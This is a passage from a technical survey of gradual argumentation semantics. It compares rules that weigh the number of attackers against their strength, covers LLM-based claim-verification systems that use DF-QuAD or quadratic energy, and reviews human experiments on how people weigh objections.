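The dense random graphs also leave little room for attackers' strength to affect the ranking. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 50 arguments and an attack probability of 0.5, each argument has about 25 attackers. By a rough estimate, that number varies by about 14% between arguments, while the average h-categoriser score of an argument's attackers varies by only about 2%, because strong and weak attackers average out. The h-categoriser therefore ranks arguments almost entirely by their number of attackers, although it doesn't satisfy CP.

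Distances are small even on the seven-argument test graph. Bbs ranks a below b, c and d, while max-based semantics ranks a above them, so the two disagree on 3 of the 21 pairs of arguments, or 14%. The h-categoriser ties all four arguments, so its distance from Bbs is 7%.

The measure also gives every pair of arguments the same weight, whereas a person deciding between two options may care about only one pair. A graph with 32 arguments has 496 pairs, so two rules that order only that pair differently have a distance of 0.2%. A low average distance is therefore much less reassuring for someone choosing between the red car and the blue car than for someone sorting a whole debate.

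It is uncertain whether real debates would give similar figures. Bonzon and colleagues would have preferred to use real debates, but online ones have features that the tested rules ignore, such as votes and supporting arguments. *GraphNLI (2022)* reports that supports make up 40% to 60% of the links in the vast majority of the discussions it uses from the debate platform Kialo. Deleting the supports would remove about half of the links and disconnect any replies below them from the main claim.

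### Rules that always agree

Only a proof can show that two rules always agree, because an experiment covers only the graphs tested. Amgoud and Beuselinck call two semantics strongly equivalent if they give the same ranking on every graph, and weakly equivalent if they never put two arguments in opposite strict orders. Two semantics are incompatible if they put some pair of arguments in opposite strict orders on at least one graph.

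The h-categoriser and the α-burden semantics with α = 1 are strongly equivalent, so the 0 between them in the table is exact. Fuzzy labelling, the three-level grounded semantics and Gabbay and Rodrigues's 2015 iterative schema are also strongly equivalent to one another. These results apply to graphs without weights. Two rules with different formulas may thus produce the same ranking, in which case a designer who needs only the ranking can use either.

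The test graph makes every rule that satisfies CP incompatible with every rule that satisfies QP. Dbs and Bbs are also incompatible, because they treat distributed defence differently, but they differ by only 0.77% in the experiment.

Two strongly equivalent semantics can satisfy different postulates, and semantics that satisfy the same postulates, such as max-based semantics and its Euler version, can still give different results on weighted graphs. Amgoud and Beuselinck imagine a committee that must hire either Carla or Paul, each with one supporting argument. If two semantics rank those arguments differently, the choice of semantics determines who gets the job. Beuselinck reaches the same conclusion in the 2023 thesis and extends the comparison to a class of equivalent semantics.

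### How quickly the α-burden semantics converges

A rule is of little use if a computer can't calculate its ranking. In 2016 Amgoud and colleagues tested the α-burden semantics on 90 graphs from the 2015 International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation. Their program starts every burden at 1 and recalculates all of them in rounds until the overall change from one round to the next falls below 0.00001.

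| α | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 |
| 1 | 37 |
| 10 | 17 |

An ordinary PC finished all 90 graphs at all three values in under two minutes. Tests with 100 values of α showed the same general pattern, with fewer rounds as α grows.

A graph of four arguments that all attack one another shows why. Close to the solution, each round leaves about 85% of the error at α = 0.3, 57% at α = 1 and 40% at α = 10. A small α magnifies the combined effect of several attackers, so the burdens swing further above and below their final values before they settle.

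Because the exact solution lies between successive rounds, the stopping rule also guarantees that each final burden is within 0.00001 of its exact value. Most pairs of arguments have calculated burdens that differ by more than 0.00002, so their order is correct for that α. If the difference is smaller, the program can't determine whether the exact burdens are equal or only very close.

"Correct" here means only that the program found the ranking the formula defines. The speed at α = 10 is no reason to give strength more weight relative to number. All three settings are fast enough to use, which removes one practical objection to the whole family.

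### DF-QuAD and quadratic energy

Recent systems combine gradual semantics with language models. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and often gives each a base score between 0 and 1. The semantics then computes the claim's strength from these arguments.

Many of these systems use DF-QuAD, a three-step method that Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016 for acyclic graphs with both attacks and supports.

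1. Subtract each attacker's strength from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1. This gives the combined attack A.
2. Do the same for the supporters to get the combined support S.
3. If A is at least S, multiply the target's base score β by 1 − (A − S). Otherwise, raise it to β + (1 − β)(S − A).

The first step uses the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. This is correct if each attacker's strength is its probability of refuting the claim and the attackers succeed or fail independently. Repeated objections are not independent, so ten copies of the same objection with strength 0.5 wrongly combine to 0.999.

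The main alternative is quadratic energy, which adds strengths instead of multiplying them. It subtracts the total strength of the supporters from that of the attackers to get E and, if E is positive, multiplies the base score by 1 − E²/(1 + E²). The table compares the two rules for a claim with a base score of 0.5 and no supporters.

| Attackers | Combined attack, DF-QuAD | Claim, DF-QuAD | Sum, quadratic energy | Claim, quadratic energy |
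|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| two at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| three at 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Under DF-QuAD, two attackers at 0.5 do less harm than one at 0.8, but three do more, so DF-QuAD satisfies neither CP nor QP. Under quadratic energy, two already do more harm. The two rules therefore put the first two rows in opposite orders, and the choice between them determines how many weak attackers outweigh a strong one.

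DF-QuAD and quadratic energy can also disagree about the seven-argument test graph. If every argument has a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD scores *a* at 0.28 and *b* at 0.25, while quadratic energy scores *a* at 0.30 and *b* at 0.40. DF-QuAD ranks *a* higher whenever the common base score is above about 0.43, and *b* higher when it is lower but still positive. Quadratic energy ranks *b* higher at any common base score between 0 and 1, and ties the two at 1.

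At a base score of 1, DF-QuAD also restores the assumption that attacks kill their targets. An attacker with strength 1 makes the combined attack 1, which reduces an unsupported target to 0. On the test graph, b, c and d, which the grounded semantics rejects, get 0, and all the other arguments, which it accepts, get 1.

### Language-model systems that use these rules

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced ArgLLMs, a system that judges whether a claim is true and is meant to let users inspect and challenge the arguments behind the verdict. ArgLLMs uses DF-QuAD but generates only one attacker and one supporter for each argument it expands. A product, a sum and a maximum all return the same value for a single attacker, so number and strength can't conflict in such a graph.

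The choice does arise in inference-time argumentation, a successor to ArgLLMs that allows any number of attackers and supporters. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) kept DF-QuAD to compare the results directly with those of ArgLLMs. The rule is also differentiable, so they can train the model that assigns base scores by sending the error in the final verdict back through the formula. A maximum would suit this less well because only the strongest attacker would receive the error signal.

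In this system the claim starts at 0.5. It counts as true at 2/3 or above, as false at 1/3 or below, and as uncertain in between. One of the baselines gives every argument a base score of 0.5, so the verdict depends only on the numbers of attackers and supporters. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with at least two of each is then always uncertain, however many more there are on one side. For example, two attackers and ten supporters give the claim a strength of 0.62. Quadratic energy would give it 0.97, which counts as true.

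The experiments varied the base scores but kept the generated arguments and the rule, DF-QuAD, fixed. On a balanced set of 750 claims, accuracy was 55.5% with constant scores, 58.5% with scores the language model gave when asked, and 67.7% with the best trained scores. The same model reached 63.5% when it answered without arguments, and 65.9% after training on the answers. Scores clearly matter a great deal, but because the rule stayed the same, these comparisons don't show whether DF-QuAD combines attackers well. Freedman and colleagues tested alternative semantics separately.

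Other work is split between the two formulas. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation (2026)* uses DF-QuAD. *Can LLMs Judge Debates? (2025)* uses its predecessor QuAD, which combines attackers with the same product but averages the effects of attack and support when an argument has both. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics (2026)* uses quadratic energy. So does ArgRAG, a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues that checks claims against retrieved documents. Documents can contradict each other, which creates cycles, and quadratic energy has a version for graphs with cycles. This is a sound technical reason to prefer it to DF-QuAD there, but it is unrelated to whether objections should add up.

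Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) compared several of these systems in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. On 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates and similar discussions, such as which side won, ArgLLMs reached about 65% accuracy, while a language model that answered directly reached 74.4%. In all six settings they tested, ArgRAG did worse than a model that read the same retrieved documents without building a graph. A formal rule for weighing arguments therefore does not guarantee better answers, though these comparisons also change how the system obtains and scores its arguments.

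Their own system for debates, Qnt-Arg, uses DF-QuAD with weights on the links and starts from a separate model's estimate of the answer. It reached 78.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 74.7% when the system started from a neutral 0.5 instead, and to 76.7% when it kept the estimate but had no separate weights for the links. They used quadratic energy when they applied Qnt-Arg to retrieved documents, but the task changed along with the rule, so the two sets of results don't isolate the rule's effect.

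One of their baselines comes closer to testing number against strength. It counts the generated arguments that directly support or attack the proposed answer, ignoring their scores, and it reached 71.8%. Qnt-Arg with a neutral start did about three points better on the same generated arguments. This suggests that using the scores improves on counting alone, but Qnt-Arg also used a second layer of arguments that the baseline left out. In several of these datasets, the right answer is whichever side persuaded an audience or won a vote, which may not be the side with the better arguments.

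The choice of semantics often cannot affect the ranking of retrieved documents. Han and colleagues built graphs in which each document is an argument and the more credible of two conflicting documents attacks the other. With ten documents per question, the grounded semantics accepted every document in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. The grounded extension never contains two arguments that attack each other, so the graphs in those cases have no attacks. Every semantics that treats unattacked arguments alike would rank all their documents equally.

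*Have You Been Convinced? (2026)*, which applies gradual semantics to discussions on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, also focuses on the initial strengths and calls them a critical but underexplored factor. This focus seems justified, since changing the common base score on the test graph is enough to reverse DF-QuAD's order.

A cleaner experiment would replace only the product with a sum or a maximum and keep everything else fixed. This would be easy to set up because, as *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation (2025)* points out, the parts of a gradual semantics are interchangeable. Base scores trained through DF-QuAD are fitted to its product and would give it an advantage, so researchers would have to train a separate set of scores for each rule, or take the scores from people who don't know which rule the scores will be used with.

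## Experiments on how people weigh many weak objections against a strong one

Amgoud and Ben-Naim justify cardinality precedence (CP) and quality precedence (QP) partly by intuition, and experiments can show whether other people share it. Several groups have asked people to rate arguments that attack each other, but they mostly tested other principles. *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons* (Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues, 2008) comes closest to testing number against strength, but it compares rules for making decisions based on pros and cons rather than attack graphs.

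### Ratings of small argument graphs

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, gave 98 master's students in Belgrade a short tutorial and then 16 tasks with two to four arguments each. The students, who knew nothing about argumentation theory, rated every argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). 57 of them saw a drawing of the attacks alongside the text, and the other 41 saw only the text.

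In one task, argument A is that a tennis match should go to the first player to win three sets, and argument B is that it should go to the first to win two, so they attack each other. C attacks A on the grounds that three sets would leave players too tired by the end of the season. D is an unconnected remark about money for young players. Void precedence (VP) requires C and D to rank above A and B, and 41.5% of the text-only group and 68.4% of the graph group rated them that way. The table gives the average compliance with each principle over all the tasks.

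| Principle | Requirement | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unconnected arguments leaves the order of the others unchanged | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity within tasks | Arguments in symmetric positions get equal ratings | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Two debates with the same pattern of attacks get the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Void precedence | Unattacked arguments rank above attacked ones | 47.3% | 73.0% |
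| Maximality | Unattacked arguments get the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

None of these principles sets the number of attackers against their strength, and Vesic and colleagues did not test CP or QP. They picked principles they could test with at most four arguments, and the four-argument version of the impossibility proof would have fit this limit. In it, h attacks c and d, which both attack a, and a test would only need to compare people's ratings of a and c. CP ranks c higher, QP ranks a higher, and the h-categoriser ranks them equally.

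CP and QP each imply VP, so any answer that violates VP violates both. More than half of the answers in the text-only group did so, even though the comparison involved no conflict between number and strength. The coarse scale may exaggerate this, because someone who thinks C is slightly stronger than A might still give both a 3, which counts as a violation.

Anonymity between tasks, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim call abstraction, requires that two debates with the same arrows be ranked the same way. Without a drawing, students ranked two such debates differently about three times in four. Vesic and colleagues suspect that the students had trouble seeing the shared structure. The debates also differed in content, and a rule that uses only the arrows cannot reproduce differences in ranking that come from content.

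A journal extension, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026), adds a second experiment, which confirmed that seeing a drawing of the graph helps people comply with some of the original principles but found no benefit for the newly added ones. A brief tutorial improved compliance with several principles, and people who had not seen a drawing benefited from drawing the graph themselves.

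### One major reason against several minor ones

*On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2008) uses the example of choosing a film, where people may count a good actress in its favour and a noisy theatre or bad reviews against it. The paper assumes that people can sort reasons into levels of importance but cannot measure that importance numerically. There are then at least three ways to compare two options.

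- **The most important reason decides.** As *Qualitative Bipolar Decision Rules* explains, a reason against one option counts as a reason for the other. The option with the most important reason on its side wins, and if both sides have a reason at the top level, the options tie.
- **Plain counting.** Each option scores its number of pros minus its number of cons, whatever their importance.
- **Levelwise tallying.** Pros and cons cancel one for one within each level. The option with the better balance at the most important level wins, and lower levels matter only if that level is tied.

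| First option | Second option | Most important reason | Plain counting | Levelwise tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one major con | three minor cons | second | first | second |
| one major con | two major cons | tie | first | first |
| a major pro, a major con and a minor pro | one minor con | tie | first | first |

Dubois and colleagues refine the first rule because it often doesn't settle which option is better. Levelwise tallying is one refinement. It also covers "Take the Best", a heuristic from cognitive psychology in which people go through the reasons in order of importance and stop at the first one that separates the options.

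Bonnefon and colleagues compared the predictions of eight heuristics with the choices of 62 people in 33 situations, and levelwise tallying predicted the choices best. In the first row of the table, where number and importance conflict, it follows importance. When the options have only cons, it is the same rule as the strongest-first ranking that satisfies QP on graphs without cycles. This result is some evidence that people give strength priority over number.

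However, the result does not rule out compensation, in which enough minor reasons outweigh a major one. A person who adds up weights, with 10 for a major reason and 1 for a minor one, makes the same choices as levelwise tallying unless the balance of minor reasons differs by ten or more between the options. The two rules could be distinguished only in situations with many minor reasons, and a comparison of purely qualitative rules does not test the weighted sum.

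The minor reasons in this experiment, such as a noisy theatre, were also minor in themselves, so the result is relevant to weighted graphs. It does not show how people treat an objection that is weak only because someone has answered it.

### Whether an answered objection still counts

In the seven-argument test graph, the choice between CP and QP matters only if a reply weakens an objection without removing it. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this with chains of three arguments. "Reinstatement" means restoring an argument by attacking its attacker. One of their chains is about a car:

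- A: the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Twenty people in Dubai rated their confidence in A's conclusion on a scale from 1 to 7, over six such chains. The average was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B and 5.2 after C. A separate group of 18 rated B's conclusion 5.1 when B appeared alone and 4.1 when it appeared with C. So the reply weakened the objection and restored most, but not all, of the lost confidence in A.

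Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment online and analysed 103 complete responses. Confidence in A fell from 5.61 to 5.21 after the objection and its reply. A second group, which saw all three arguments at once, gave A an average of 5.12, so presenting the arguments one by one did not explain the drop. Every group still saw A first, however, so the order of the arguments may have played a role.

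These figures allow a rough guess about how several answered objections compare with one unanswered objection. In the original experiment, an unanswered objection lowered A's rating by 1.9 points and an answered one by 0.7. If these losses add up, three answered objections would lower the rating more than one unanswered objection. With the replication's loss of 0.4, it would take five. But no one in either experiment rated an argument with two answered objections, so the losses may not add up, just as they don't under max-based semantics.

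Objections other than B may cause the remaining loss. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection prompts people to think of others that nobody has ruled out. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tried to test this by telling a third group in advance which general considerations would come up. This group gave higher ratings both before and after the attack, but the gap between the two ratings remained, which casts doubt on the explanation.

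They find another explanation harder to rule out. B says that the battery is working and A assumes that it is not, so a participant could think that A and B attack each other, and likewise B and C. If B also attacks C, then C does not clearly defeat B, and even someone who believes that a defeated objection has no force should rate A lower.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues conclude that the data support, at best, the view that an argument is better off unattacked than attacked. Participants compared an argument only with itself at an earlier stage, whereas void precedence (VP) also ranks different arguments against each other. Cardinality precedence (CP) would need much more support, because these experiments never compared many weak attackers with fewer, stronger ones.

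Cramer and Guillaume's *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) provides evidence that a defeated objection has no force. The study used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, with both text and drawings. The grounded semantics and CF2, a semantics designed to handle cycles of odd length, predicted people's judgments best. But these semantics give each argument a status and not a degree, so people's judgments could match them despite a small loss like the one Rahwan and colleagues found.

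### When content supplies the strength

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, asked 1,048 people in Britain and the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, each argument in a chain of three. In one version, A is the claim that it will not rain today, B is the objection that the clouds mean rain, and C is the reply that these are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. Only 10.3% to 16.5% of participants, depending on the version, rated C at least as high as A and A above B. Compliance with Void Precedence (VP) ranged from 44.4% to 69.8%.

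People who saw the rain version without a drawing gave C an average rating of 4.14, B 3.16 and A 2.30. They rated B above A, the argument it attacks, even though C attacks B. These averages violate QP, which requires A to rank above B if C ranks above B. CP does not apply to A and B because each has one attacker. The discussion-based, burden-based, h-categoriser and max-based semantics all rank A above B.

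This result may be weaker evidence against all of these rankings than it looks. Petrović and colleagues mention as a possible explanation that A is a bare claim, while B and C each give a reason. A weighted graph can represent this difference by giving A a lower basic strength. If B and C have a basic strength of 1, the weighted h-categoriser gives C a score of 1 and B a score of 1/2, and it ranks A below B whenever A's basic strength is under 0.75. In the experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, where every argument had a premise, the defended A averaged 5.2 and the attacked B 4.1, although different people rated them.

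The second version of the chain had the same arrows but was about natural and laboratory-made water. Ratings of the unattacked C were about half a point lower than in the rain version, and fewer people complied with VP. Showing participants the graph made no significant difference in either version. Petrović and colleagues point out that their participants, unlike those in Belgrade, had no tutorial and may not have known how to use the graph.

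Participants may also disagree with the researchers about how the arguments relate to each other. In one dialogue from Polberg and Hunter's *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), at most half of the participants recognised all the intended relations at any step, and only 30% did so at the final step. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren found in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* that people's judgments matched the formal theory in most cases, with some significant deviations that seem to come from implicit knowledge. A participant whose rating departs from a semantics may therefore be applying a different rule, or applying the same rule to a different argument graph.

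A direct test of number against strength would have to control for both. Researchers could use the seven-argument graph and give different groups the same objections, with replies in one group and without them in another, so that differences in wording cancel out. They would also ask participants which arguments attack which. They could then add more objections to a, each with one reply, until people preferred b. Someone who follows CP would prefer b from the second objection onwards, and someone who follows QP never would. For everyone else, researchers could estimate α, the parameter of the α-burden semantics, from the number of objections at which the preference changes.

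### From people's judgments to a standard

Even a clear result from such a test would only describe how people reason. Whether a designer should copy it depends on what the ranking is for. Rahwan and colleagues are interested in software that argues with people, and its designer needs to know what people find convincing. Based on their results, they advise that such a program not raise an objection to its own argument, even if it has a reply ready.

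A ranking meant to show which arguments deserve acceptance needs a justification other than experiments on how people reason. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people often reason badly about probabilities, but few conclude from this that probability theory is wrong. They think experiments can support a weaker demand, that a standard should use concepts people find natural and should not be too hard to follow. Apart from experiments, the only defence they found for preferring fewer attackers was Amgoud and Ben-Naim's remark that it is "natural".

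Cramer and van der Torre combine experiments with postulates to investigate which semantics matches what people consider a rational judgment. This seems more useful to a designer than raw ratings, because people can recognise some of their own judgments as mistakes. But it still relies on people's opinions about rationality, and people may disagree in exactly the cases where CP and QP conflict.

When a decision can be judged by an independent standard, such as expected cost, a rule that describes people well can still give bad advice. Suppose the red car costs 1,500 euros more than the blue car, which a buyer regards as a major drawback, while the two objections to the blue car seem minor but have an expected cost of 900 euros each. Levelwise tallying recommends the blue car, even though it is 300 euros more expensive on average.
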